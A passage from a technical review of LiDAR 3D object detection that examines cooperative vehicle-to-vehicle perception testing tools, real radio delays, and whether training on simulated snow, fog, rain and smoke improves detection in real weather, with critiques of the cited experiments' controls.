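The three weather losses are suspiciously similar. In the middle of the ranges tested, about 61 per cent of the echo from a car at 50 m survives fog and 91 per cent survives rain, so fog should do much more harm than rain. The losses are probably similar because Kilic and colleagues' program applies a threshold that deletes points with a weak recorded return, even in light rain.

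The small loss from position errors is also surprising, since the largest errors could move a distant car out of its box. One possible reason is that a partner vehicle helps most with detecting objects near itself, and a wrong heading moves those objects least. The systems may also have learned to tolerate misalignment, because V2V4Real already contains positioning errors, as Guo notes in the paper on a later tool.

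Across all seven operators, AP fell by 10.2 points (13 per cent of the starting score) for objects within 30 m, 15.4 points (32 per cent) between 30 and 50 m, and 12.6 points (31 per cent) beyond 50 m.

AP fell least for late fusion, from 55.1 to 48.7, and most for F-Cooper, from 60.7 to 45.4. F-Cooper merges features by keeping the largest value at each location, so a large noise value from a partner can displace a correct one from the car's own scan. V2X-ViT and AttFusion, which learn how much weight to give each vehicle's features, were less affected by lost features. AttFusion's AP fell more than late fusion's, but at 54.5 on the altered scans it was still well above it.

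### When a partner makes detection worse

AP does not show whether a car would have done better alone, so Guo and colleagues count *misleading cooperation errors*, in which the car finds a labelled object with its own scan but the cooperative system misses it. Avoiding these errors is a minimal requirement, since the car could have used only its own scan.

To find them efficiently, CooTest generates many altered scenes and keeps the 10 or 15 per cent with the highest score. Before a final rescaling, the score is

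−(1 / (n_own · n_coop)) · Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ,

where n_own and n_coop are the numbers of boxes that the car detects alone and with its partner, sᵢ is the confidence of the car's i-th own box, and vᵢ is the share of that box which the cooperative boxes cover. The score rises when confident boxes disappear. It requires no labels, because it compares two outputs for the same scene.

Because the score is divided by both box counts, the search tends to select busy scenes and scenes with many false boxes, as well as the errors it is meant to find. Suppose a car working alone detects two vehicles, each with a confidence of 0.9, and the cooperative system detects only one of them. The score is −0.9/(2 × 1), or −0.45. In a crowded scene where both methods find the same 20 vehicles, again with a confidence of 0.9, the score is −18/(20 × 20), or −0.045, so this scene ranks higher although it contains no error.

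The results fit this. When 10 per cent of the scenes were kept, the six systems together made 6,354 misleading cooperation errors in guided selections and 3,658 in random ones. For V2VNet, guidance raised these errors only from 443 to 587 but lowered AP from 53.1 to 15.9. Such a large drop with so few extra misses suggests that the search mainly found scenes in which V2VNet produced false boxes.

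The count also leaves out cases where cooperation fails to correct an existing error. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, distinguish six error patterns. The system can miss an object, misplace it or detect one that isn't there, and cooperation can either introduce the error or fail to correct it. Failures to correct were more common in most of the configurations they tested.

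### Changing an object in every vehicle's scan

CooTest disturbs the data but does not change the traffic. To test whether cooperation reveals hidden and distant objects, a tester has to change the traffic and show that change correctly from every vehicle's viewpoint. If a program adds a car to only one vehicle's scan, the two vehicles' scans conflict over whether the car exists.

Guo's tool, V2XGen, therefore chooses a position for the new object in shared world coordinates and converts it into each vehicle's own coordinates. The object must be on the road and not collide with anything in any view, and at least one partner must see more than a tenth of it. A separate virtual LiDAR for each vehicle then calculates the points and shadows. For example, one car may record the object's front while the other records its side, partly hidden behind a truck.

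The conversion treats the vehicles' recorded positions as exact, but in V2V4Real they are not. When the two scans are merged, a real car can appear slightly doubled, while an inserted car lines up perfectly. Inserted cars may therefore be easier to detect than real ones, and a retrained system could learn to recognise them by their alignment.

V2XGen looks for two kinds of error. An *occlusion error* is a missed or badly placed object that is at least partly hidden from the receiving car. A *long-range error* is a missed or badly placed object more than 50 m away. The search gives the most weight to errors that a partner should have prevented. If the system misses a car that is 80 per cent hidden from the receiver but only 10 per cent hidden from its partner, the occlusion score rises by 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If the car is 80 per cent hidden from both, the score rises by 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.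 The long-range score works the same way with distances, and the search averages the two scores.

For AttFusion on V2V4Real, the guided scenes contained 1,695 occlusion errors, almost four times as many as the 429 in randomly selected scenes. But the share of hidden objects that the system got wrong only about doubled, from 18 to 35 per cent. The guided scenes must therefore also have contained about twice as many hidden objects, so the increase in errors came about equally from more hidden objects and a higher error rate.

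### How realistic are the changed scenes?

Guo compared V2XGen with a combination of older single-vehicle programs, using the Fréchet range distance, a statistical measure of how much generated scans differ from real ones (lower is better).

| | V2XGen | Single-vehicle programs |
|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real, one change per scene | 186.6 | 199.5 |
| V2V4Real, three changes | 232.2 | 281.2 |
| V2X-Real, one change | 24.7 | 52.5 |
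| V2X-Real, three changes | 65.6 | 79.8 |

V2XGen did better in every comparison, though for one change on V2V4Real the difference was only 6 per cent. In a separate survey, 22 participants, most of them with experience in autonomous driving, also preferred its scenes for all five types of change. The absolute scores mean little, because the score for one change is more than seven times higher on V2V4Real than on the other dataset, even though the same program makes the same kinds of change in both.

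Some of the failures may be due to unrealistic test scenes. Guo found a significant negative correlation between the distance score and AP for all six systems, which means that they did worse on less realistic scenes. Guo concludes that there is no evidence of unrealistic changes lowering accuracy, but artefacts could cause this pattern. So could the number of changes, since three changes make a scene both less realistic and harder. Comparing scenes with the same number of changes would help to separate the two explanations.

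### Retraining on half of the test recordings

Both tools supply scenes for retraining, and both papers report large gains. For CooTest, Guo and colleagues split V2V4Real's test recordings in half, generated training scenes from one half and tested on altered versions of the other, using the same seven operators for both. After five more training epochs, AP rose by 3.8 points (early fusion) to 11.2 points (late fusion), and misleading cooperation errors fell by 26 to 76 per cent. On the original test scenes, average accuracy rose by 3.1 per cent, and only F-Cooper's fell slightly.

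Late fusion merges boxes by a fixed rule, so it has no fusion network that could learn to handle late or damaged messages. Its large gain after retraining can only have come from the detector that each vehicle runs on its own scan. That detector may have learned to cope with simulated weather, or it may have benefited from more training on similar streets.

The V2XGen experiments provide better evidence because Guo retrained each system on three kinds of scene and tested it on unaltered recordings. Each AP score in the table is an average of three training runs.

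| System | Before | CooTest scenes | V2XGen, random selection | V2XGen, guided selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 59.4 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Late fusion | 55.2 | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| V2VNet | 64.4 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| V2X-ViT | 64.7 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| AttFusion | 65.0 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 74.6 |
| F-Cooper | 60.7 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| **Average, V2V4Real** | 61.6 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 70.0 |
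| **Average, V2X-Real** | 52.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.1 |

These gains are on real, unaltered scans, but retraining also gave the systems new recordings. As with CooTest, the seeds came from half of the original test split, while the "before" scores belong to systems trained only on the training split. Neither paper's tables include a control retrained on the same recordings without the transformations.

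Random selection alone produced 6.1 of the 8.5 points gained on V2V4Real and 8.4 of the 10.8 on V2X-Real, so guided selection added about 2.4 points on average on each dataset. For AttFusion, random selection produced 5.8 of the 9.6 points. Some of the gain from guided selection may come from the choice of scenes rather than the altered objects, because the search also decides which recorded scenes enter the training data, and busy scenes contain more labelled cars. For V2X-ViT, the 3-point difference between guided and random selection is no larger than the spread between training runs.

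Training on CooTest's scenes raised AP on unaltered V2V4Real scans by 5.1 points, although the scenes add only bad weather and faulty communication, with no new or moved objects. Learning to handle damaged data seems unlikely to help this much on undamaged scans. Extra training on the local recordings is a simpler explanation, and it would also explain why late fusion gained between 11 and 13 points from all three kinds of scene. If so, most of the published gain could come from the local data. A control trained on the untransformed recordings would settle the question, and it would be easy to run because it needs no generated scenes.

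V2XGen's guided scenes raised AP by similar amounts on altered and unaltered scans, so these gains do not show a specific benefit for altered scans either. On V2V4Real, AP rose by an average of 9.1 points on altered scans, compared with 8.5 on unaltered ones. On V2X-Real, the gain was slightly smaller on altered scans.

### Do the two halves share drives?

The size of the local advantage depends on how the researchers divided the test recordings. Guo split them randomly into two equal parts, and the CooTest paper does not explain its division. Neither says whether the two parts contain different drives. V2V4Real's test split has only nine drives, so a random division into equal parts most likely assigned individual scans rather than whole drives.

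In that case, about 94 per cent of the test scans would have at least one of the four scans recorded closest to them in time in the seed half. The search uses only some of the seeds, but many test scans would still closely match scans in the training data, and a system could score well by memorising the parked cars.

Separating the drives would remove this shortcut but not every local advantage, because all of V2V4Real comes from four types of road in Columbus, Ohio, according to *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023). A better experiment would take its seeds from the original training split and keep the whole test split for testing. Its scores would then be comparable with other published results on V2V4Real. Training on half of the test data makes that comparison invalid.

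### Simulated drives with a faulty link

In the 2025 study of error patterns, Guo and colleagues connected four cooperative systems to a complete driving program in the simulator CARLA. They delayed the partner's data by 500 to 1,000 ms, or shifted it by up to 60 cm and rotated it by up to 0.6 degrees. A car without partners had a driving score of 69.1, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

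| System | Normal link | Delay | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

Every cooperative system drove better than the car alone with a normal link, but three of the eight combinations drove worse with a fault. Position errors were the most harmful fault for early fusion and F-Cooper, while delay was the most harmful for V2X-ViT, even though its original dataset included delay. Delay mostly caused missed objects, and position errors mostly caused misplaced ones.

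These differences appear to come from only 19 routes, because all the reported collision rates are multiples of one nineteenth. The car using V2X-ViT crashed on 5 routes with a normal link and 8 with a delay, and the car without partners crashed on 7, so one or two different outcomes could change the order. The results still show that position error can matter much more than CooTest's loss of 1.8 per cent suggests, at least with larger shifts.

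### Delays and losses on a real radio link

For CooperScene, Wu and colleagues equipped three cars and a roadside unit with commercial C-V2X radios, which let vehicles exchange data directly using technology from mobile phone networks. They measured how fast the radios could carry data, then calculated how old each system's data would be on arrival. The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 with three partners.

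| System | Data per scan | Sending time | AP with an unlimited link | AP with C-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 50 | 13 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 MB | 10 s | 50 | 33 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 57 | 36 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 52 | 41 |

CooTest simulates delays of up to 300 ms, which is about the shortest delay in these measurements (298 ms, for CoSDH with a single partner). V2X-ViT needs 1.3 seconds to receive data from one other car, and V2VNet needs more than a minute. CooTest's loss of 8.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how these systems would perform over such a radio.

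Extra partners can even make detection worse, because they share the same radio channel. With an unlimited link, V2VNet's AP rose from 23 with only the roadside unit to 50 with all three partners, but over C-V2X it fell from 20 to 13.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues kept the messages within the link's capacity by sending only a thinned-out set of points from inside the labelled boxes. The average delay was then only 31 ms, but about 38 per cent of the packets were lost, and detection was still worse than with a perfect link. CooTest's loss operators are somewhat harsher, replacing half of the features on average.

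The pattern of loss matters too. Wu and colleagues split the data into packets of 2,100 bytes, so a 59.5 KB message from CoSDH needs 29 packets. If 38 per cent of packets were lost independently, only about one message in a million would arrive complete. An intermediate fusion system on such a link has to work with incomplete messages or wait for missing packets to be resent. Fifty finished boxes would fit in a single packet, so they would arrive either complete or not at all, and the next scan would bring another chance a tenth of a second later. This favours late fusion on a poor link, although it is less accurate on a good one.

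The measurements come from one group of vehicles and radios built to Release 14 of the mobile phone standard, an early version of C-V2X. Newer radios may carry more data, but heavy traffic would put more senders on the same channel.

### Sending only what has changed

The mismatch between message size and radio capacity has led researchers to ask which data most need to arrive on time. In *Fresh, Not Full*, Yang, Xu and Yang (2026) replayed CooperScene recordings with CoSDH and a delay of eight scans, based on the measured 893 ms. AP at a 3D IoU of 0.7 fell from 23.8 to 17.0, a relative loss of 29 per cent. On a separate set of recordings, a delay of one scan caused about half of the loss. This fits the calculation above, since the detection of a 4.5 m car can be at most 80 cm out of place to count as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.7. In one scene, a car moved 5.6 m during the delay, and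 the system missed it and reported a false car at its old position.

They then kept the late messages, added a small stream of current features that arrived on time, and compared ways of choosing which squares of the feature grid to send. Sending the squares where the sender was most confident of an object, a common method, recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost AP, and choosing at random recovered up to 8 per cent. Sending the squares that had changed most since the receiver's last version recovered about 80 per cent, with 6 per cent of the data. Choosing by confidence can select objects such as parked cars, which the receiver's old data already show correctly.

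Sending more data could reduce detection accuracy if the data arrived late. In a smaller comparison, a stream with 11.3 per cent of the original data arrived one scan late and scored 5.4 AP points lower than a stream with 6.1 per cent that arrived on time.

The method requires each sender to keep an exact copy of what the receiver holds. This worked perfectly in the replay, where a fixed model of the link determined when each message arrived. If a real radio loses more than a third of its packets, the copy will soon be wrong unless the receiver confirms what it has received. Those confirmations take up capacity and can get lost too. The replay also assumes that both vehicles know their relative position exactly.

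*LR-V2X* (2026) addresses lost packets and tests its method on real recordings from V2X-Real and DAIR-V2X, a Chinese dataset with one car and one roadside unit. It adds the packet losses to the recordings afterwards, as *Fresh, Not Full* does with delays. Fewer tests run the detector while the radio operates. Yang and colleagues mention one, V2X-ReaLO, which measured message size and delay during operation, but over Wi-Fi.

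## Does training on simulated weather help in real weather?

Bad weather is one of the few disturbances for which labelled real recordings exist, so researchers can train a detector on simulated snow and test it in real snow. Simulation helped in most of these experiments. Its effects ranged from a 2.4-point drop in AP for cars in real rain, after training on simulated rain, to a 47-point rise for pedestrians in real smoke, after training on simulated smoke. The experiments with the best controls found gains of only 1 to 3 points on average. In the experiments with much larger gains, the training and test scans usually differed in more than the weather.

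### Seven detectors in real snow

Hahner and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with their snowfall program. They trained seven detectors from scratch on STF's 3,469 clear training scans, then trained them again with one scan in ten altered to simulate a wet road and snow falling at a random rate of up to 2.5 mm/h.

They tested on 3,916 real snowy scans, grouped by how many points a snow filter would remove from a 10 × 2 × 2 m box in front of the vehicle. Scans with at least 80 such points counted as heavy snow (1,404 scans), and those with 10 to 79 as light snow (2,512 scans). The table gives AP for cars of medium difficulty up to 80 m away, without and with simulation, averaged over three training runs.

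| Detector | Heavy snow | Light snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 39.69 → 41.79 | 41.13 → 41.79 | 45.36 → 45.71 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 39.47 → 40.76 | 41.25 → 41.57 | 45.19 → 45.20 |
| CenterPoint | 38.68 → 40.14 | 40.91 → 41.23 | 44.11 → 44.33 |
| Part-A² | 36.59 → 37.52 | 38.03 → 38.66 | 42.81 → 42.45 |
| PointRCNN | 36.68 → 37.51 | 39.04 → 39.15 | 41.79 → 41.34 |
| SECOND | 36.08 → 37.03 | 37.77 → 37.11 | 42.10 → 42.31 |
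| PointPillars | 30.85 → 31.38 | 34.09 → 34.18 | 38.24 → 38.17 |
| **Average** | 36.86 → 38.02 | 38.89 → 39.10 | 42.80 → 42.79 |

All seven detectors improved in heavy snow, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. In light snow the average gain was only 0.2 points, and SECOND got worse. Average AP in clear weather did not change, so the gain is specific to snow, unlike many of the retraining gains described earlier. The original detectors, trained on the unaltered scans, serve as a control. The program altered existing scans without adding any, so both versions of each detector trained on the same number of scans of the same streets.

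Hahner and colleagues do not report how much the three runs differed, so the half-point gain for PointPillars could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for gains in all seven detectors. If the simulation had no effect and each detector's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would rise about once in 128 such experiments.

The gain was largest for nearby cars, averaging 2.1 AP points within 30 m, 1.0 between 30 and 50 m, and 0.3 beyond 50 m. However, the detectors started with an AP of only about 7 on the most distant cars, and the gain was between 3 and 5 per cent of the starting score at every distance.

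Training on simulated snow alone worked at least as well as training on simulated snow with a wet road, raising AP in heavy snow by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 for both. For PointPillars, adding the wet road removed most of the benefit, lowering AP from 32.94 to 31.38.

Whether training helped depended on the simulator. When Hahner and colleagues replaced their own simulator with the snow simulator by Kilic and colleagues, average AP in heavy snow fell 0.5 points below that of the original detectors. Training on simulated fog lowered this average by 0.3 points, and PV-RCNN trained on fog scored 38.19, 1.5 points below its original score.

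In the experiment by Teufel and colleagues, training on simulated fog helped in real snow, but their baseline used no alterations. For their baseline, Hahner and colleagues used each detector's default training, which already includes standard alterations.

### Five detectors in real fog

In 2021, the same team tested its fog program on 786 real STF scans in dense fog. The program added fog to most of the training scans, with a density chosen at random for each scan. AP for cars rose for all five detectors, by an average of 2.8 points. SECOND gained the least (42.99 to 44.01) and Part-A² the most (38.15 to 42.75). The older fog model by Bijelic and colleagues raised AP by 1.9 points on average, about 0.9 points less than the team's more physical model.

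As with snow, most of the benefit came in severe conditions. In light fog, the average gain was 0.4 points and two detectors got slightly worse. Clear-weather AP stayed about the same. The fog test used a more lenient IoU threshold than the snow test (0.5 instead of 0.7), so the larger gain in fog does not show that fog is easier to simulate.

The results for pedestrians in dense fog were less consistent. PointRCNN improved from 38.38 to 43.47, but PV-RCNN fell from 41.92 to 40.65 and Part-A² lost 1 point. The test scans contain fewer pedestrians (490) than cars (1,186), so chance affects the pedestrian scores more. They contain only 28 cyclists, so the cyclist scores are very weak evidence.

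### When the sensor and the city change too

Anand and colleagues obtained much larger gains with ReaLiTy, which adds snow with a physics-based simulator and assigns new return strengths with a neural network. They trained PV-RCNN on several sets of 4,000 scans and tested it on real snowy scans from CADC. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Trucks |
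|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clear KITTI | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| 4,000 KITTI with simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| 2,000 clear KITTI and 2,000 real CADC | 32.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
| 2,000 KITTI with simulated snow and 2,000 real CADC | 39.5 | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| 4,000 real CADC | 47.9 | 41.6 | 44.3 |

Training on simulated snow raised AP for cars by 21.6 points, about ten times the same detector's gain on STF. But the starting points were very different. STF's clear and snowy scans come from one recording project with the same sensors, whereas KITTI and CADC differ in much more than the weather.

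Snow probably accounts for only a small part of the difference between KITTI and CADC. Tang and colleagues trained one detector on clear scans from the CADC vehicle, mostly on matching roads, and another on snowy scans. In real snow, the first scored 3.2 points lower than the second. In the other study, the detector trained on clear KITTI scans was 41.1 points behind. The two studies used different detectors and scoring rules, but these are unlikely to explain why the gaps differ so much.

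ReaLiTy may close half of this gap because it simulates more than snow. Its network learned return strengths from real CADC scans, so the altered KITTI scans also imitate CADC's sensor. Anand and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving clear KITTI scans the return strengths of CADC's sensor without adding snow. They show examples of such sensor conversion but do not test a detector on it. The number of beams does not seem to be the main obstacle. Both nuScenes and CADC have 32 beams, but a detector trained on clear nuScenes scans did no better (5.9 AP for cars) than one trained on clear KITTI scans.

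The same problem affects the comparison between real and simulated snow. Training on real CADC scans beat training on simulated snow by 19.5 points for cars, but the real scans also came from the same sensor and city as the test scans. Pitropov and colleagues recorded all of CADC in one region, over about 20 km of driving, so the training and test scans show much the same surroundings. The lead is therefore weak evidence of how realistic the simulated snow is.

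The two mixed training sets allow a fairer comparison. Each contains 2,000 real CADC scans and 2,000 KITTI scans, which are clear in one set and have simulated snow in the other. The simulated snow added 6.9 points for cars, 7.5 for pedestrians and 7.7 for trucks. When nuScenes replaced KITTI, it added between 7.5 and 8.2 points. ReaLiTy therefore still helps when the training set already includes real scans from the target sensor and city, though some of the benefit may come from imitating the sensor.

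### How much is a simulated scan worth?

In their paper on PICWGAN, the system that ReaLiTy extends, Anand and colleagues also trained PV-RCNN on 2,000 real CADC scans alone. This provides a baseline for measuring how much simulated scans add to a small real dataset. The simulated scans are of artificial streets from VoxelScape, with added snow.

| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
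| 2,000 real | 29.6 | 25.4 | 21.2 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, physical return strengths | 30.4 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, learned return strengths | 37.7 | 33.6 | 31.2 |
| 4,000 real | 45.2 | 40.1 | 41.8 |

Adding 2,000 simulated scans with learned return strengths raised AP by 8 to 10 points, about half as much as adding 2,000 more real scans. For cars, nearly all of this gain depended on the learned return strengths. The same number of simulated scans with return strengths from a physical formula added less than 1 point, so longer training on more scans cannot explain the gain. For trucks, however, scans using the physical formula provided 7 of the 10 points, perhaps because the artificial streets gave the detector more trucks to learn from.

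Training on the artificial scans alone was nearly useless (6 AP for cars), while training on 2,000 real CADC scans gave 29.6 AP. In the ReaLiTy experiment, 4,000 KITTI scans with simulated snow did about as well as those 2,000 real scans, at 28.4 AP. Small differences between the two papers are not meaningful, because training on 4,000 CADC scans gave 45.2 AP in one and 47.9 AP in the other.

Training on real scans may have had an unusually large advantage in this experiment. The 4,000 training scans and 2,500 test scans make up 93 per cent of CADC's labelled scans, so however the researchers divided them, the detector probably trained on many of the streets it was tested on.

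The paper also reports gains in rain, but Anand and colleagues tested on KITTI scans with simulated rain because they knew of no large public dataset with labelled scans in real rain. The results therefore don't show whether the training helps in real rain.

### Real rain, and learning from unlabelled scans

*WILD SAM* tests on real rain. It uses MSU-4S, a Michigan State University dataset with about 3,000 training and 2,000 test scans for each kind of weather. The researchers trained on labelled summer scans and compared two remedies, one of which was to add copies of those scans with rain or snow simulated by Kilic and colleagues' program.

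The other approach was to learn from real scans in bad weather without labeling them by hand. A detector trained on summer scans predicts boxes in the rainy or snowy training scans, and a new detector is trained on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. Many of them are wrong. If a predicted box contains few points (fewer than 50 for a car or 20 for a pedestrian or bicycle), a program moves the points onto the surface of a densely scanned summer object of the predicted class. This gives even a bush mistaken for a car the shape of a car.

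The table gives AP for cars, pedestrians and bicycles, followed by the average of the three.

| Training scans | Rain, PV-RCNN++ | Snow, Voxel R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Summer only | 20.9 / 40.9 / 2.4, average 21.4 | 21.0 / 29.5 / 22.5, average 24.3 |
| With simulated weather | 18.5 / 39.2 / 2.9, average 20.2 | 23.9 / 44.0 / 28.1, average 32.0 |
| With pseudo-labels | 22.4 / 48.8 / 5.1, average 25.4 | 25.0 / 42.7 / 23.3, average 30.3 |
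| With both | 22.0 / 48.6 / 6.1, average 25.6 | 25.3 / 43.0 / 25.7, average 31.3 |

Training on simulated rain made the detector worse in real rain, while pseudo-labels improved it by 4 points. In snow, simulation did slightly better than pseudo-labels, and combining them brought no further gain. The rain program deletes LiDAR points with a weak recorded return even in light rain, which may explain the poor result. But the rain and snow results also come from different detectors, so weather may not be the only reason they differ.

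Several findings suggest that the gain in snow came only partly from learning about snow. When the researchers used both remedies, the versions trained for snow detected cars in real rain better than the versions trained for rain. Voxel R-CNN gained 4.4 points in rain from snow training and 1.8 from rain training, and PV-RCNN++ gained 3.3 and 1.1. In real snow, rain training improved Voxel R-CNN's pedestrian detection by 13.9 points, about as much as snow training (13.5). Raising the simulated snowfall rate from 5 to 20 mm/h also made little difference, lowering the average AP from 32.0 to 30.6.

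The full method triples the number of scans in each training step, and each of its three sets also supplies objects for pasting into scans. More training and more pasted pedestrians could therefore explain part of the improvement. The study did not test this with a control trained on extra copies of the untransformed summer scans.

Cars remained hard to detect in snow with every remedy. On MSU-4S, Voxel R-CNN scored 69.0 on cars in summer and 21.0 in snow, a drop of 48 points, and the best version recovered only about 4 points. Tang and colleagues measured a drop of only 9.3 points on mostly matched roads, which suggests that the summer and winter recordings in MSU-4S also differ in traffic, places or labelling. Simulated snow cannot correct those differences.

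### Real smoke

To test their smoke simulator, Zheng and colleagues built a test set called LiSmoke. They released smoke from fire-safety canisters and used a car-mounted 64-beam LiDAR to record 4,000 scans of vehicles and 5,300 of pedestrians. They trained four detectors on clear scans from Waymo Open, with and without simulated smoke. The last column gives AP for cars in clear weather on Waymo Open.

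| Detector | Cars, heavy smoke | Cars, light smoke | Pedestrians, heavy smoke | Pedestrians, light smoke | Cars, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 34.1 → 43.5 | 47.0 → 53.3 | 28.4 → 35.1 | 24.7 → 38.2 | 81.2 → 78.6 |
| PV-RCNN | 35.3 → 44.5 | 49.4 → 60.5 | 18.6 → 48.0 | 17.9 → 65.0 | 84.1 → 83.1 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 40.5 → 47.4 | 57.7 → 62.5 | 27.8 → 44.6 | 18.9 → 46.6 | 84.2 → 83.2 |
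| PointPillars | 10.6 → 27.0 | 4.2 → 37.5 | 8.8 → 24.1 | 13.1 → 31.1 | 80.1 → 79.8 |

Training on simulated smoke improved every detector on both classes in both densities of smoke. Simulated fog helped much less, raising AP for cars in heavy smoke by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 10.5 for simulated smoke.

The detailed fluid simulation was less important. The team's earlier neural network, which doesn't use one, raised AP for cars in heavy smoke by 7.5 points. For pedestrians, AP differed by less than 1 point between the two simulators for every detector.

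Smoke only partly explains why the original detectors did so badly. Three of the four detectors were worse at finding pedestrians in light smoke than in heavy smoke, and PointPillars showed the same pattern for cars. Something else must also have made the test difficult, probably the change from Waymo's sensor to a different one. The paper gives no scores for smoke-free scans from the new sensor, so part of the retrained detectors' improvement may come from handling unfamiliar scans better in general.

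The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. The LiDAR stayed in the same position, and at ten scans a second, 2,000 scans take little more than three minutes. The 47-point gain may therefore depend on a few people in a few places.

Training on simulated smoke lowered AP for cars in clear weather by 0.2 to 2.6 points in the main experiment, but some other settings lowered it far more. Zheng and colleagues varied how far the simulated plumes could lean. With a limit of 20 degrees, CenterPoint had its best AP in heavy smoke (51.8) but scored only 59.4 in clear weather. With a limit of 30 degrees, it scored 48.7 in heavy smoke and 79.0 in clear weather. The large difference in clear weather may come from a failed training run rather than the angle. Even so, a developer who looked only at the smoke scores would have chosen the 20-degree version, which lost about 20 points in clear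 weather.

### Filtering, pseudo-labels and real labels

Developers can also filter the scans, use pseudo-labels or label real scans recorded in bad weather. The table compares simulation with these methods where the same experiment tested both. Each figure is the change in AP points relative to a detector trained only on clear-weather scans.

| Test | Simulated weather | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
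| Heavy snow, STF, cars | +1.2 | Snow filter: −0.9 |
| Dense fog, STF, cars | +2.8 | Filter comparing two echoes: +0.4 |
| Rain, MSU-4S, three classes | −1.2 | Pseudo-labels: +4.0 |
| Snow, MSU-4S, three classes | +7.6 | Pseudo-labels: +6.0 |
| Snow, from KITTI to CADC, cars | +21.6 | Real labels for half of the scans: +25.8 |

Filtering did worse than simulation in both experiments that compared them. The snow filter that Hahner and colleagues tested deletes real points along with the snow, and it did more harm when there was less snow. On average, it lowered AP by 0.9 points in heavy snow, 2.6 in light snow and 3.5 in clear weather. A vehicle using this filter would at least need to switch it off in clear weather.

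The fog filter keeps only points that appear in both the strongest and the last echo of a pulse. This is safer because the echo from a solid object is usually both the strongest and the last, but the filter cannot restore lost points.

A filter may be more useful in extreme snow. Yang and Bos found that filtering improved detection on WADS-3D but not on CADC. They suggest that detectors can ignore moderate amounts of snow but not the much heavier snow in WADS-3D, where one scan contained 19,386 snow points, compared with at most 4,447 in CADC. Training may also help explain the difference, since only the detectors tested on CADC were further trained on scans from the dataset they were tested on.

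Pseudo-labels use real weather data and need no annotators, but they depend on the detector that generates them. If it misses nearly every bicycle in the rain, as it did on MSU-4S, there are few correct bicycle labels to learn from. The detectors trained with both pseudo-labels and simulation found more objects but also produced more false boxes.

The benefit of labelling real snowy scans depends on which scans the developer already has. When the only clear scans came from another city and sensor, 2,000 real CADC scans added 25.8 points. When the clear scans came from the same vehicle on similar roads, real snowy scans added only 3.2 points in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. The 1.2 points that simulated snow added on STF are reasonable by comparison, since even real snowy scans might not have added much more. STF and CADC differ too much to say what share of the possible gain the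 simulation achieved.

None of these experiments shows the minimum number of labels a developer needs. The smallest set of real snowy scans that Anand and colleagues tried had 2,000 scans, which is still a lot to label. Training on 50, 200 and 500 real scans, with and without simulated ones, would show when simulation stops being worthwhile.

### Adding radar

Radar waves pass through fog and snow much better than laser light, so some detectors combine LiDAR with radar. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, tested several of these detectors on K-Radar, a dataset of real recordings in seven kinds of weather. They also trained some of the detectors on simulated weather and tested them on the real recordings.

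The table shows the results for L4DR, an existing detector that uses both sensors. The scores are averages over six real conditions (overcast, fog, rain, sleet, light snow and heavy snow) at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Errors in a box's height don't affect the ground-plane score.

| Training scans | AP on the ground plane | AP in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weather and simulated light fog | 50.6 | 25.5 |
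| Normal weather and simulated light fog, snow and wet ground | 56.1 | 30.0 |
| Normal weather and real rain and sleet | 65.4 | 36.4 |

Training on three kinds of simulated weather worked better than training on one, but training on real rain and sleet worked better than either. The detector trained on real weather also averaged 67.1 on the ground plane across the other four conditions, so its advantage did not come only from being tested on rain and sleet. But the real recordings also added new streets and traffic, while the simulated ones reused the normal scans. No detector was trained only on normal weather, so the results don't show how much the simulation helped.

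The experiment also doesn't show how much radar adds, since it has no version of L4DR without radar. But radar did not solve the problem of heavy snow. After training on real rain and sleet, L4DR scored 31.7 on the ground plane in heavy snow and 68.3 in normal weather. It scored 81.3 in fog, higher than in normal weather, so the foggy drives must have been easier in other ways.

Li, Geng and colleagues propose an additional network that uses the radar data to repair LiDAR features damaged by weather. With the same detector, it raised average ground-plane AP from 66.0 to 72.7 on the four conditions missing from training. Processing time rose from 30 to 71 milliseconds per scan, still within the 100 milliseconds between scans on many sensors.

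Training on real recordings of milder weather did not prepare L4DR for severe weather either. After training on real light snow, it scored 30.6 on the ground plane in heavy snow, slightly less than after training on rain and sleet. The difference was larger in 3D, where it scored 16.6 after light snow and 21.9 after rain and sleet. A developer who can record only light snow may therefore still need to simulate heavy snow, where the STF experiment found the largest gains.

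## Do the gains carry over to new places, new sensors and cars in service?

In the snow experiments, a detector appeared to lose far more accuracy from the change of city and sensor between KITTI and CADC than from the snow. A company that moves its cars to another country, or fits the same detector to a bus, can expect a similar loss even in clear weather. Developers try to prevent this much as they prepare for snow, by altering training scans to imitate the new conditions. They remove beams, resize cars or calculate what a sensor would have recorded from another position.

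### How place and sensor change a scan

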